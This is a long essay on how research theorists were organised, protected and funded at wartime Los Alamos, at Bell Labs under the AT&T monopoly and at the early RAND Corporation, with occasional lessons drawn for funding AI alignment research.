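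The June 1943 rules for dealing with the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, which was developing reactors to make plutonium, were fairly typical. Named representatives could write to one another, and those from Los Alamos could visit Chicago. Anyone else who wanted to go there to discuss a specific question needed special permission from Groves's office. The representatives could discuss chemistry, metallurgy and certain nuclear properties, but not how production reactors worked or how a weapon would be built. They also could not compare when Los Alamos would need large amounts of plutonium with when it would be available. Three people at Los Alamos were allowed to know the production estimates.

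The estimates that arrived that summer were vague and contradictory. The Governing Board complained that it could not make a schedule and that delays were certain. In November 1943 Oppenheimer finally got permission to visit the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The problem eased in the spring of 1944, mostly because material began to arrive.

In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman says the Army had told most workers at Oak Ridge nothing about the purpose of the material they were purifying. The physicist Emilio Segrè got permission to visit because the plant kept measuring its uranium incorrectly. He saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified solution the same way. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant would never have that much in one place. They didn't know that in water, a far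 smaller amount can start a reaction whose radiation kills people nearby.

Theorists at Los Alamos calculated safe limits, and Feynman took them to Oak Ridge. By his account, a colonel wanted him to give the staff rules without reasons. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then learned to do the calculations and redesigned the new plant. Feynman is a storyteller, and no other account of the conversation is available here. But Hawkins and colleagues confirm that the theorists did safety calculations for the Oak Ridge plants, and that Teller became the whole project's consultant on this danger.

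The policy of free talk also carried a security risk. Klaus Fuchs, who came with the British theorists and worked on the implosion calculations, was a Soviet spy. Feynman later realized that Fuchs had carried secrets to Santa Fe in the same car Feynman had borrowed from him. Compartmentalization might have limited what Fuchs learned about other divisions, but it would not have helped much with the implosion calculations, which he had to understand to do his job. Isolation protects a laboratory from accidental leaks, but it does not stop a trusted member from deliberately giving secrets away.

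### Did telling the operators why make them faster?

Feynman told a well-known story about the IBM machines at Los Alamos. They were business equipment that read numbers from punched cards, and each machine did one kind of operation, such as adding or multiplying. Frankel worked out how to cycle a deck of cards through a room of them, so that together they could do calculations too long for the division's staff to do by hand.

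Before the machines arrived, the theorists tested the procedure with a room of women using desk calculators. Each woman did one step and passed the card on, and one only cubed numbers. The women worked as fast as the machines were expected to, but they got tired, while the machines could run for three shifts a day.

The machine operators were young soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment, whom the Army had picked for their engineering ability. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant. Frankel had become fascinated by the machines and was making one print a table of arctangents, which the laboratory already had. When Feynman took over, the group had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got special permission from the security officers for Feynman to explain the work to the operators. They became excited, worked at night, invented better procedures and finished nine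 problems in the next three months.

Hawkins and colleagues report that the machines arrived in early April 1944 and that Frankel left the group nine months later, in January 1945. They name Nelson as the group's leader after that and say Feynman still led T-4, so Feynman may have supervised the computing without a formal title. They don't say how many problems the group finished.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Going from three problems in nine months to nine in three is a ninefold increase, from a third of a problem a month to three. But later in the same talk, Feynman recalls Christy saying that the group was producing nearly two problems a month, which makes the increase less than sixfold. A Los Alamos National Laboratory page about Feynman says that the time for each calculation fell from three months to less than three weeks, at least a fourfold improvement. The page quotes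 a biography of Feynman, so it may not be independent evidence. A large improvement is very likely, and these figures are consistent with anything from a fourfold to a ninefold increase.

Feynman credits the explanation, saying that telling the operators "what it was" was all that was needed. But his account includes other causes. The group had a new supervisor who paid attention to it. It also began running two or three problems at once, with a differently colored deck for each, so no machine stood idle. This raised the number of problems finished per month without making any single problem quicker. When Christy asked for one urgent result within about a month, Feynman for this reason at first said it was impossible.

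The operators met that deadline with a method they worked out themselves while Feynman was away for three days after his wife's death. When he came back, they told him to get out and leave them alone. A wrong number on one card spoiled only the neighboring cards in the next cycle, then their neighbors, and so on. The operators therefore ran a small deck of about ten cards around the mistake instead of starting again. The small deck went around faster than the full deck of about 50, caught up with it and replaced the spoiled cards.

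People seem unlikely to take this risk with numbers that mean nothing to them, so the explanation probably mattered, though no one can say how much of the increase it produced. The explanation took one lecture and a special permission. Yet for months the laboratory had withheld the purpose of the work from the people doing its most important calculations, even though it had won the right to free exchange and its director ran security.

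### The theorist who wanted another problem

Teller had been thinking about a hydrogen bomb since 1942, before the laboratory existed. An atomic bomb would set off this far more powerful weapon. Research on it was part of the original plan for Los Alamos, but it soon looked slower and harder to develop than the atomic bomb. When the Governing Board discussed what to do in February 1944, Groves's adviser Richard Tolman said that the laboratory had a long-range obligation to study the weapon even if the war did not require it. In practice, the policy became to continue the research only to the extent that it did not interfere with the main program.

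The following month, Teller's group was responsible for both the hydrogen bomb and the theory of implosion, which was becoming urgent. The arrangement did not work, and in June Teller left the division with a small group to work on the hydrogen bomb. Peierls, who led the British theorists, took over implosion.

In the 1954 essay, Bethe blames Teller. He recalls that Teller had been among the first to argue for implosion and had made two important contributions to it, but declined to lead the group that would do the detailed calculations. British scientists, including Peierls and Fuchs, came to help partly because the division was short of people. Teller also spent long hours on alternative designs and on unlikely ways the main design might fail. This irritated Bethe because Teller had been a close friend and, at first, the division's most valuable member. Bethe insists that he, not Oppenheimer,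 released Teller, and only at Teller's own request, after Teller had twice failed to do the necessary work.

Teller later explained that Bethe had wanted him to do detailed calculations, which he was not especially good at, while he wanted to pursue the hydrogen bomb and other new ideas. The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on whether Teller neglected a duty or Bethe gave a theorist the wrong job. Hawkins and colleagues avoid the quarrel and describe the move as recognizing that Teller's work was exploratory, while the rest of the division had to supply data for a design.

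Bethe's essay calls for some caution because he wrote it in reply to a book that had given Los Alamos no credit for the hydrogen bomb, and in the year of the government's security proceedings against Oppenheimer. But his complaint about the workload is credible, since the division did have to find another leader and more staff.

The separation worked fairly well as management. The implosion calculations were now led by someone who wanted to do them. Teller reported directly to Oppenheimer, sat on the new Technical Board and continued to advise Oak Ridge on safety. In September Teller's group joined a new division under Enrico Fermi, set up to investigate promising ideas outside the main program. The laboratory kept an original thinker with only modest disruption to its urgent work. Its mistake had been to give a critical task to someone whose main interest was elsewhere, and it could probably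 have made the separation earlier.

Letting the group work apart from the division's other calculations carried a risk that became clear only after the war. In 1946 Teller's group produced calculations that seemed to settle a central question about the hydrogen bomb, but the computers of the time could not check them properly. In 1950, after President Truman had approved a full-scale program, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, on his own initiative, redid the work with Cornelius Everett without high-speed computers, and they found that the earlier result was wrong. Bethe blamed Teller for urging a huge program based on calculations he must have known were incomplete, but not for the error itself.

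In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found the first half of a better approach. Ulam came to it while working on ordinary atomic bombs, which Bethe took as evidence that important ideas can arrive indirectly. Teller's persistence succeeded, but only after someone else had been free to spend months checking the work everyone was relying on. A sponsor who lets a theorist leave the main program for another problem should also pay for someone to check the results.

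### Visitors, departures and the division after 1945

Visitors corrected some of the division's weaknesses during the war. Most of the theorists were nuclear physicists with little experience of how fluids move, and Hawkins and colleagues admit that the division's work on this subject was too formal and mathematical. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluids, and John von Neumann gave the theorists a simpler physical understanding. Taylor also pointed out a kind of instability, which changed the direction of the implosion program. A group of 30 theorists with similar training may not notice such a gap in its knowledge.

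When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr visited Los Alamos, people were too impressed to disagree with him. Feynman recalls that Bohr's son telephoned him early one morning to arrange a private talk before Bohr met the senior scientists. Bohr had noticed that Feynman was the only person who would say when an idea was crazy. They argued for about two hours before Bohr called in the others.

When the war ended, most of the theorists left. By Bethe's count, the division fell from more than thirty scientists to eight in 1946. Many had university posts waiting and felt a duty to their students. Physics departments that had taught about 50 graduate students before the war now had 100 or even 200. Scientists also disliked secret work, and it was unclear whether the country needed a large weapons laboratory in peacetime. The postwar volume of *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961) reports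 that some people inside Los Alamos wanted to turn it into a monument, and others wanted it to do only peaceful research.

Norris Bradbury became director in October 1945 and tried to build a permanent staff. The laboratory stopped paying for departing employees' journeys home, which forced people to decide quickly whether to stay. It also ran lecture courses for junior staff whose education the war had interrupted. About 700 people attended, and about 130 earned college credit. A water shortage that winter led some employees to leave.

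Bradbury also kept on many former staff as consultants. In August 1946, fifty-seven consultants met the staff of all the Manhattan Project laboratories to discuss the technical program. Using consultants was a sensible way to support a division of eight, because they already knew the problems and could be useful in a short visit. They had learned the work by doing it full time during the war, so a new program would not have such people to call on.

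The Theoretical Division continued on a smaller scale and gave more attention to the hydrogen bomb. By 1954 it had grown to more than fifty scientists. Bethe attributed this growth to the graduate students whom the departing theorists had trained after returning home. Los Alamos still has a Theoretical Division, which now works on subjects ranging from nuclear physics to biology.

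## Bell Labs: theorists whom engineers could consult

The theorists at Los Alamos gave up most of their freedom to choose problems because they expected the war, and their jobs there, to end soon. Bell Telephone Laboratories employed theorists for six decades, so it could not ask the same of them. Its mathematicians answered whatever questions engineers brought and spent some of their remaining time on problems no engineer had asked about. This arrangement needed a sponsor with a steady income and little competition.

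### Who paid, and why AT&T could wait

AT&T owned most of the country's local telephone companies, the long-distance network and Western Electric, which made the equipment. Together they were known as the Bell System. AT&T and Western Electric jointly owned Bell Labs. According to *Memories* (Noll, 2015), the memoir of an engineer who worked there in the 1960s, AT&T paid for the research and Western Electric for most of the development.

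AT&T charged the local companies a percentage of their revenue, partly to pay for research. Regulators let those companies set prices that covered approved costs, so telephone customers paid for the theorists. In the mid-1960s, research cost only about 0.3% of the Bell System's revenue, or three cents of a $10 telephone bill.

Noll puts the formal Research Area at about 6% of the staff and research at about 12% of the budget. Six percent of the 14,000 employees in 1965 would be roughly 840 people. A former Bell Labs director who wrote the foreword to Noll's book gives 10%, and Gilliam, in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, reports figures from 7% to 18%, depending on the year and the source. Some development departments also did research, which may explain part of the difference. Whichever figure is used, theorists were a much smaller group. The mathematics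 center had about 55 mathematicians in the early 1980s, when Bell Labs had more than 20,000 employees.

AT&T could wait for research results because it expected to run the same network decades later, and competitors were unlikely to use the results first. It was also so large that one modest improvement could pay for a great deal of research. A Bell Labs executive liked to say that a plastic telephone cable covering developed by the company's chemists had saved more money than the research budget for a decade.

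Sometimes years passed before anyone had a use for the work. In the 1940s researchers built experimental systems that turned speech into a string of digits, and they worked out the theory behind them. Some years later engineers realized that the method could carry several calls on one pair of wires, and it became the basis of digital telephony.

AT&T's patience with research had limits. Regulators expected to hear about the benefits of research, and William Baker, who ran the Research Area from 1955 to 1973, regularly explained those benefits to telephone company executives.

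### Kelly's rule against following an invention

Mervin Kelly became director of research in 1936 and president of Bell Labs in 1951. In a 1950 lecture to the Royal Society in London, he presented the laboratory as an example of "an institute of creative technology". He thought Americans paid too much attention to research and mass production and too little to the steps between them. He saw basic research, development, engineering and manufacture as a single process.

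Kelly nevertheless wanted researchers to stay in research. He told the Royal Society that they needed as much freedom as university scientists and should not follow their discoveries even into the first stage of development. Those who did, he said, would lose touch with their field, and many would eventually stop producing good research. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* describes how he applied this to the transistor, the small electronic switch and amplifier that replaced the vacuum tube. After William Shockley's group produced the first one in 1947, Kelly put another manager in charge of developing it. This left Shockley free to continue his research, and he soon came up with a better design.

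This form of protection is unusual. Kelly saw that success could take theorists away from theory, because the person who had an idea seems the obvious choice to turn it into a product. Most managers worry instead that a program will take theorists away for unrelated urgent work.

Kelly chose systems engineers from research, development and telephone operations to connect research with the telephone network. They learned what was breaking, what repairs cost and what the researchers had recently discovered, then looked for matches between the network's problems and the new discoveries. Gilliam estimates that they made up about 10% of the staff, so Bell Labs may have had as many people finding problems for researchers and uses for their work as it had doing basic research.

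### Fry's department of consultants

Western Electric created a small mathematics section in May 1922 to help engineering groups that couldn't afford a mathematician of their own. Thornton Fry was its only mathematician, with a few assistants to do calculations. The section became part of Bell Labs in 1925. The communications volume of Bell Labs' *A History of Engineering and Science in the Bell System* (1984) names seven other mathematicians who worked elsewhere in the Bell System in the 1920s. Later, too, most of the mathematicians at Bell Labs worked outside the mathematics department.

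The company already had good reasons to value them. To send speech by radio, an engineer multiplies a steady carrier wave by the speech signal. For a carrier of frequency C and one speech tone of frequency f, the result is

cos(2πCt) · cos(2πft) = ½ cos(2π(C + f)t) + ½ cos(2π(C − f)t).

The transmitter therefore produces two new frequencies, one above the carrier and one below it, and each contains the whole speech tone. John Carson of AT&T realized in 1915 that sending one of them was enough, which halves the range of frequencies a call needs. Fry later called this a mathematical invention that nearly doubled the number of long-distance calls a line could carry. Yet some radio engineers insisted for more than a decade that the two new frequencies were a mathematical fiction.

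Carson also corrected other engineers who hoped to save still more space by varying the carrier's frequency instead of its strength. In 1922 he proved that this would use more space. But he considered only space, and he went on to conclude that frequency modulation had no advantage at all. In the 1930s Edwin Armstrong, an independent inventor, showed that it could greatly reduce noise if engineers gave it a wide enough band.

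In *Industrial Mathematics*, Fry (1941) explained how to manage such people. He wrote that a typical mathematician wants the general case. If an engineer asks how a measuring instrument with one mirror will vibrate, the mathematician studies a fiber with any number of mirrors, while the engineer wonders what use a second mirror could be. This habit makes mathematicians poor at running projects but good at seeing that several projects have the same problem. Fry concluded that an industrial mathematician should be "a consultant, not a project man".

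The department's rules followed from this. Engineers could ask for help without permission, but they were not required to consult the department. Mathematicians could give advice without a work order and did not have to report on it afterwards. The Labs spread the department's costs over all their activities, so an engineer with a small or vague question did not have to decide whether the answer would be worth a fee.

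Fry worried most that his mathematicians would become unavailable. In industrial research, he wrote, "the urgent job always tends to take precedence over the important one." A mathematician who takes over an urgent project can no longer advise anyone else. The department occasionally had to accept such projects but tried to get rid of them as soon as it could.

Fry also thought that mathematicians should not advertise their work, because engineers would stop consulting someone they saw as a competitor. Management therefore learned about the department's work almost entirely from engineers' praise, which was generous but erratic and went to whoever had helped with the most important job of the moment. Fry tried not to let it determine raises. He also warned against hiring anyone who explained their work incoherently. Interviewers tended to blame their own ignorance of mathematics when they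 couldn't follow a candidate, but a candidate who can't make an interviewer understand won't be able to help an engineer either.

The weakness of this system is that engineers have to know when they need a mathematician. Los Alamos avoided the problem by attaching theorists to experiments before anyone asked a question. To deal with it at Bell Labs, Fry relied on sociable mathematicians, and the Labs later had its systems engineers. Attached theorists are probably better for a program with a deadline and a known list of experiments, while consultants suit one whose most useful questions could come from anywhere.

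### How consulting led to research

Consulting brought Fry's department more interesting problems than it could answer in a few days. Long-distance telephone lines, for example, used a chain of amplifiers, and each one added distortion. In 1927 a Bell Labs engineer, Harold Black, saw that an amplifier could correct itself by subtracting a small part of its output from its input. If the amplifier alone multiplies a signal by A, and a fraction β of the output goes back, the whole device multiplies the signal by

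G = A / (1 + Aβ).

With A = 100,000 and β = 0.01, G is 99.9. If the amplifier deteriorates and A falls by half, G is still 99.8.

Signals take time to travel around the loop. At some frequencies the returning part arrives late enough to add to the input instead of reducing it, and the amplifier may howl. Harry Nyquist found a general test for this in 1932. Hendrik Bode, one of the mathematicians, then worked out how sharply designers could reduce an amplifier's gain at high frequencies without making it unstable. The results apply to any system that corrects itself by feedback, including a gun that follows an aircraft. Fry ran the mathematics department through 1943, and Bode took over after him.

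This kind of work was hard to pay for under a pure consulting system, because no single engineering group had reason to buy a general theory. In the 1930s the department got its own fund. In his 1934 request, Fry explained that some mathematical work was valuable in total but too small, or too "exploratory", to handle as separate jobs. According to Bell Labs' history, mathematicians had done such work before, but this document gave it official recognition. As more of it succeeded, the department became less of a consulting office and more of an independent research group.

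The same thing seems to have happened elsewhere. A National Academies survey of industrial and government laboratories found that mathematicians often spent little of their time consulting on company problems and could spend a lot on research they chose themselves. Cook (2018), in *Mathematics in Industry*, quotes Fry as saying in 1956 that a mathematician's indispensable function is "formulating problems, not solving them". Engineers may eventually learn to solve a familiar type of equation without help, but they will still bring in problems that nobody has yet put into mathematical form.

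### Shannon: from secret telephones to information theory

Claude Shannon joined the mathematics department in 1941 and worked on wartime problems, including cryptography and the control of antiaircraft guns. Bell Labs was building the Army a secret telephone system, which linked Washington and London from 1943. It turned speech into numbers from 0 to 5, added a random number from 0 to 5 to each one, and sent the remainder after division by 6. The random numbers, called the key, came from phonograph records. Each end had an identical copy, and operators used each record only once.

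If the speech number is 4 and the key number is 5, their sum is 9, so the system subtracts 6 and sends 3. An eavesdropper who picks up the 3 learns nothing about the speech number, because each of the six possible speech numbers would produce a 3 with exactly one key number, and all the key numbers are equally likely. Shannon proved that any cipher this secure needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages, which is why the records had to last as long as the conversation.

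Most ciphers use a much shorter key, so Shannon also asked how much intercepted text a codebreaker would need. He measured uncertainty with the formula

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum covers all of them. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an uncertainty of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none.

A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so a codebreaker starts with about 88 bits of uncertainty about the key. If English used all 26 letters equally and in random order, each letter would carry 4.7 bits. Real English is much more predictable, and 1.5 bits is a reasonable estimate. The difference of 3.2 bits per letter, called the redundancy, allows the codebreaker to find the key. Dividing 88 by 3.2 gives about 28 letters, after which there is usually only one sensible solution.

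In a classified 1945 report, *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, Shannon observed that a codebreaker has almost the same task as a receiver at the end of a noisy line. The codebreaker must recover a message that a key has altered, and the receiver must recover one that noise has altered. Redundancy helps both. A cipher designer should therefore remove redundancy, while an engineer with a noisy line should add it in a form that lets the receiver correct errors.

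His 1948 paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, calculated how far this can go. For a channel with bandwidth W, signal power S and random noise of power N, the maximum rate for reliable messages is

C = W log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second.

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Doubling the signal power adds only about 3,000 bits per second, while doubling the bandwidth at the same signal-to-noise ratio doubles the capacity. An engineer can use these figures to decide which improvement is worth buying.

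The theorem did not include a practical code that reached the limit. In 1950, Richard Hamming, another Bell Labs mathematician, published the first error-correcting codes. He had become annoyed with a computer that detected its own errors but then abandoned the job. David Slepian and others developed the mathematics further, and engineers needed decades to get close to Shannon's limit.

Information theory had sources besides the Army's request. In 1939, before he joined Bell Labs, Shannon wrote to the engineer Vannevar Bush that he was working on the general properties of systems for sending information. He also built on papers from the 1920s by Nyquist and Ralph Hartley about how fast telegraph and telephone lines could carry signals. Shannon later said that his work on cryptography and his work on communication had developed together from about 1941 and that he couldn't separate them.

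In cryptography, Shannon worked on a problem in which uncertainty and redundancy clearly mattered, and Bell Labs gave him seven years to develop his ideas. No engineer had asked for the 1948 paper, so the department would have had trouble charging his hours to anyone's project if it had been required to.

### A department for theoretical physicists

Theoretical physicists had no department of their own at Bell Labs until 1956. After the war, they worked in groups with experimenters and chemists. Philip Anderson, who arrived in 1949 and later won a Nobel Prize, described this period in an interview, *Philip W. Anderson* (Kojevnikov, 1999). His group, which studied solids, had 15 or 20 people. It had two heads, the difficult Shockley and the calmer Stanley Morgan, who soothed the people Shockley had upset.

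Shockley offered Anderson a one-year job as a kind of assistant. Anderson asked for a regular, permanent post and got it, although formally everyone's contract ran from year to year. Shockley then assigned him to calculate the behavior of ferroelectrics, crystals that stay electrically polarized without an outside voltage. Anderson decided that Shockley's explanation was right in principle but that nobody could yet get realistic numbers from it. He turned to antiferromagnets, materials in which neighboring atoms act as tiny magnets pointing in opposite directions. Charles Kittel, another theorist in the group, had suggested the subject.

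Anderson thought the choice was his, but he learned much later that Morgan had been defending it to the other managers and that Shockley had wanted to fire him. An invitation to speak at a major physics meeting made him much harder to fire. He concluded that theorists at Bell Labs could do what they liked if it succeeded, had some possible relevance to the company and left them time to advise colleagues. Because he is describing a risk that worked out for him, his account can't show how many others took the same risk and failed.

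Conyers Herring first came to Bell Labs for two or three months at the end of 1945, left to teach for a semester at the University of Texas, and returned for good in July 1946. In *W. Conyers Herring* (Hoddeson, 1974), he recalls that Bode had earlier tried to interest him in the mathematics department, but he wanted to do physics. He regarded talking to colleagues as part of his job, and it took a sizable part of each day. He enjoyed helping them and was frustrated when he couldn't. The company spared him most of the paperwork. He had to write a number on his records to show which budget his work belonged to, and he changed the number when told to.

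The physicists also educated one another. They took turns presenting chapters of advanced books, and Herring taught quantum mechanics and statistical mechanics during working hours. Audience members wrote up the lectures for everyone else. Two eminent university scientists, John Slater and Peter Debye, came about once a month to discuss the group's work.

By the 1956 reorganization, theorists had some of the conditions they would have expected at a good university. Herring was elected head of the new department, according to the summary of Hoddeson's interview. Anderson held the post from 1959 to 1961, according to the American Institute of Physics's *P. W. Anderson*, and Melvin Lax held it from 1962 to 1964. Short terms kept the department from losing good theorists to management for the rest of their careers. They also made it harder for one person to decide what everyone worked on according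 to their own taste, as Shockley had tried to do.

Outsiders came to Bell Labs to work as well as to advise. The university theorists Walter Kohn and Joaquin Luttinger spent summers there in the 1950s. Bell Labs' own theorists could also go away for long periods. Anderson spent a year in Japan before the department existed and another in Cambridge, England, just after leading it. When he first arrived at Bell Labs, he had not felt free to travel as he liked.

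The theorists stayed in contact with the experimenters after getting a separate department, because the two groups still worked in the same buildings and kept their old habits. Around the time the department began, Anderson was puzzling over measurements that George Feher's group had made on silicon containing small amounts of phosphorus. He showed that disorder in a material can trap electrons that would otherwise move through it, which was part of the work that won him the Nobel Prize.

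### How much freedom there was

Invention & Technology explains that no company policy gave Clinton Davisson freedom of research at Bell Labs in the 1920s, although people often remember the lab as a place where scientists did whatever they wanted. His assigned work on vacuum tubes came from a patent dispute, and he had to persuade his managers to let him study the wave behavior of electrons. That study won Bell Labs its first Nobel Prize, in 1937.

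Karl Jansky discovered radio waves from space in the early 1930s while looking for sources of static in transatlantic radio calls. By the magazine's account, managers barred him from studying them further because astronomy was not their business. His supervisor, Harald Friis, later disputed this and wrote that Jansky had never asked to continue. In either case, researchers outside Bell Labs went on to develop radio astronomy.

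Kelly loosened these limits for a few people. In 1938 he set up a small group, including Shockley, that could choose its own problems in the physics of solids. He warned his superiors in 1940 that such work would not bring immediate results but might be very important later. Most scientists had less freedom to choose their work. *Business Week* reported in 1954 that the freedom was partly an illusion, because the laboratory picked people who would want to do what it needed.

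Baker, a manager, likewise told Noll that managers chose the areas of research but did it in a way that made people feel free. He was annoyed by claims that his researchers could work on anything. Each year department heads ranked their scientists against one another, and someone who produced little might have to change assignments. Managers also closed whole lines of work, such as a study of intelligence in pigeons.

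Hamming, who spent 30 years at Bell Labs, gave more weight to the individual in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*. He thought scientists did great work by deciding to attack important problems, and he reserved Friday afternoons for thinking about large questions. But he also found constraints useful. Bell Labs would not give him a big staff of programmers, so he began to think about how computers could write programs themselves. He noticed that colleagues who kept their office doors closed got more done in the short run but, ten years later, didn't quite know which problems were worth working on. He thought ideal working conditions could do harm, and gave the Institute for Advanced Study as an example.

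Hamming and Noll disagree less than they seem to, because Hamming was describing how scientists could use the freedom they had, and Noll was describing who decided how much freedom they got. Both were looking back on careers that had gone well.

New theorists could have too much freedom. When John Pierce, later a senior research manager, arrived in 1936, he was told to do research on vacuum tubes and given almost no other guidance. He called this "close to cruel and unusual punishment". He found his direction by talking to people who needed better tubes. Pierce guessed that for every person who needed more freedom, ten needed help finding their way.

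Shannon had more freedom than almost anyone. After 1948 his managers let him build chess machines, ride a unicycle in the corridors and keep his door closed. When he left for MIT in 1956, he wrote to Bode that this freedom had always seemed "something of a special favor". Gilliam judges that he accomplished little in this period compared with his earlier years. The comparison is harsh, since hardly anyone produces work as important as information theory twice, but it suggests that his best work came while engineers could still interrupt him.

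The company was patient with unfinished physics but less tolerant of research that threatened its business. In the 1970s Noll made a rough calculation which suggested that home telephone customers were subsidizing businesses, an awkward result for a monopoly under attack from the government. By his account, managers punished him by telling him to leave Bell Labs, and he transferred to AT&T. Around the same time Bell Labs built up a group of economists, partly to answer government economists who favored competition. An alignment program could be similarly intolerant of a theorist who concludes that its main approach won't work.

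### After the monopoly

The US government ended the arrangement through two antitrust cases against AT&T, the monopoly that paid for it. In a 1956 settlement of the first, AT&T kept Western Electric but gave up its existing transistor patent rights and agreed to stay out of the general computer business. The second led to AT&T's breakup on January 1, 1984, when seven new regional companies took over local telephone service. AT&T kept long-distance service, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs, while about 3,000 of the laboratory's 22,000 employees formed a separate research company for the regional firms.

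A few years after the laboratories were separated, the National Science Foundation asked Noll to measure the effects, and he found that together they had kept their funding and staff. But he was uncertain about the future, and Pierce was more worried. In 1986 Pierce wrote that selling equipment was a much less stable source of income than providing an essential service. He also thought the laboratory had lost its mission of improving communication for the whole country.

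In 1990 Arno Penzias, the head of research and a Nobel Prize winner, reorganized Bell Labs around the company's more immediate needs, after keeping the old system going for as long as he could. Robert Dynes, a physicist who left for the University of California, said that doing good research and leading one's field had once been enough. Now the important test was relevance to the company's business. Many others applied for jobs at the University of Illinois.

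AT&T spun off its equipment business in 1996 as Lucent Technologies, which took the Bell Labs name and most of the laboratory. The laboratory still did good science. When an editor from *Physics Today* visited in 1998, its president was Arun Netravali, a theorist who had helped invent digital television. Physics Today's *Theorists in industry* (2010) records that Netravali liked Bell Labs because it was "a problem-rich environment". But Lucent could not pay for research on the old scale. The French company Alcatel bought Lucent in 2006, and in 2008 the merged company confirmed that it was withdrawing from basic physics.

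The breakup was one of several causes. From the late 1950s, young electronics companies in California offered scientists a chance to become rich, which Bell Labs could not match. Noll felt that the place had already changed for the worse by 1973, after Pierce left and Baker became president. He also thought that Western Electric had become inefficient because its main customers had to buy from it. The steady income that protected theorists also protected bad projects. Bell Labs spent more than $500 million on the Picturephone, a video telephone that consumers did not want.

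Still, the timing suggests competition mattered more than the size of the budget. Funding held up for several years after 1984, but AT&T could no longer assume it would be the one to benefit from a discovery 20 years later. A levy on AI companies could give alignment theorists a similarly steady income, but they would also need a sponsor that expected to use their results. At Bell Labs, a theorist's freedom had depended on that expectation and on the judgment of a few managers. No contract guaranteed this freedom, so AT&T could withdraw it without breaking a promise.

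## RAND: mathematicians under a broad military contract

RAND's mathematicians worked under a broad contract with the US Air Force, which was firmer support than the managers' goodwill that Bell Labs' theorists depended on. For about 15 years the contract gave them nearly as much freedom as a university would have, although RAND mostly studied bombers and missiles and the Air Force supplied nearly all the money.

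### From an aircraft company to a nonprofit

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted civilian scientists to keep working on air power in peacetime. In October 1945 he met Donald Douglas, the head of Douglas Aircraft, and several engineers to plan Project RAND, short for "research and development". By March 1946 it was running as a separate division of Douglas in California. The contract, quoted in Hounshell's *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (1997), describes the work in terms that name no product or deadline, as "a continuing program of scientific study and research" to provide "independent objective analyses".

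RAND fit awkwardly inside Douglas, which sold aircraft to the Air Force while one of its divisions was giving the Air Force privileged advice. By 1948 Douglas's managers thought this apparent conflict of interest was hurting their chances of winning aircraft contracts. RAND's researchers disliked working in a company devoted to products.

The Air Force's chief of staff approved RAND's separation from Douglas in February 1948. RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation on May 14, and the contract moved to it on November 1, according to *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. The Ford Foundation gave the new corporation an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, says this provided $1 million in operating capital. In 1952 Ford enlarged its loan so that RAND could study new subjects.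 Ford's money made RAND legally separate from Douglas, but it could not have replaced the Air Force's funding.

### Who chose the questions

RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), an anniversary volume, lists the founders' principles. Researchers would have access to Air Force decision-makers but remain independent of them, and RAND would choose its own research subjects "as much as possible". The volume is celebratory, so its account of a "partnership of trust" needs checking against particular cases.

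RAND could start its own studies and turn down Air Force requests that did not suit its staff, according to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*. Nobody seems to have counted how often it refused. In an interview published by Columbia University Libraries (2006), Frank Stanton, who chaired RAND's board in the 1960s, remembered no RAND proposal that the Air Force had blocked. He also said that the Air Force wanted some studies that RAND was less interested in, but he did not say whether RAND declined them. RAND generally discussed its own ideas with the Air Force before starting, so researchers may have dropped unwelcome ones before the Air Force had to block them.

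RAND's clearest refusal came in the 1950s, when senior officials asked its president, Frank Collbohm, whether RAND would take charge of the systems engineering for the intercontinental ballistic missile, a much larger job than a study. Collbohm said no because he feared it would change RAND unacceptably. Bruno Augenstein, who wrote RAND's main report on the missile, thought this fear was overstated. But Mervin Kelly had kept Bell Labs researchers out of development for much the same reason, and the firm that accepted the missile job became a large engineering contractor.

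RAND could also change the question it was asked. In 1951 the Air Force asked where to put new overseas bases for its bombers, assuming the bombers would take off before a Soviet attack arrived. Albert Wohlstetter's team asked instead which bases would leave enough bombers to strike back after a surprise attack. They recommended keeping the bombers farther from the Soviet Union and protecting the bases better. Many officers disliked the recommendations, but they helped change American nuclear strategy.

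The political scientist Bruce L. R. Smith made this study a central case in a 1966 book about RAND. According to the review *Science, Government, and the Case of RAND*, Smith's main question was why RAND had satisfied both itself and its sponsors when comparable organizations had not. Hounshell objects that the bomber study was a tiny part of RAND's work and that histories built around it are misleading. They are especially misleading about the mathematicians, who could prove theorems without persuading the military to change its operations.

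Others had less freedom. In the late 1950s the Air Staff delayed the release of a study on limited nuclear war because it contradicted accepted strategy. Carl Builder, a longtime RAND analyst, writes in the anniversary volume that people with radical ideas often had to get past skeptical colleagues and nervous managers before they could argue with the Air Force.

### Williams's department

The mathematics department began as part of a section for the "evaluation of military worth". Three of its members, John Williams, Olaf Helmer and Edwin Paxson, had worked for the government's wartime Applied Mathematics Panel and hoped to find a general science of warfare. In December 1946 they discussed the program with consultants. The statistician Samuel Wilks wanted to stay close to data on weapons and their effects, because every step away from the data added uncertainty. Helmer wanted methods for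 making decisions when the uncertainty could not be removed. The group chose a plan closer to Helmer's. The section later split into departments of mathematics, economics and social science.

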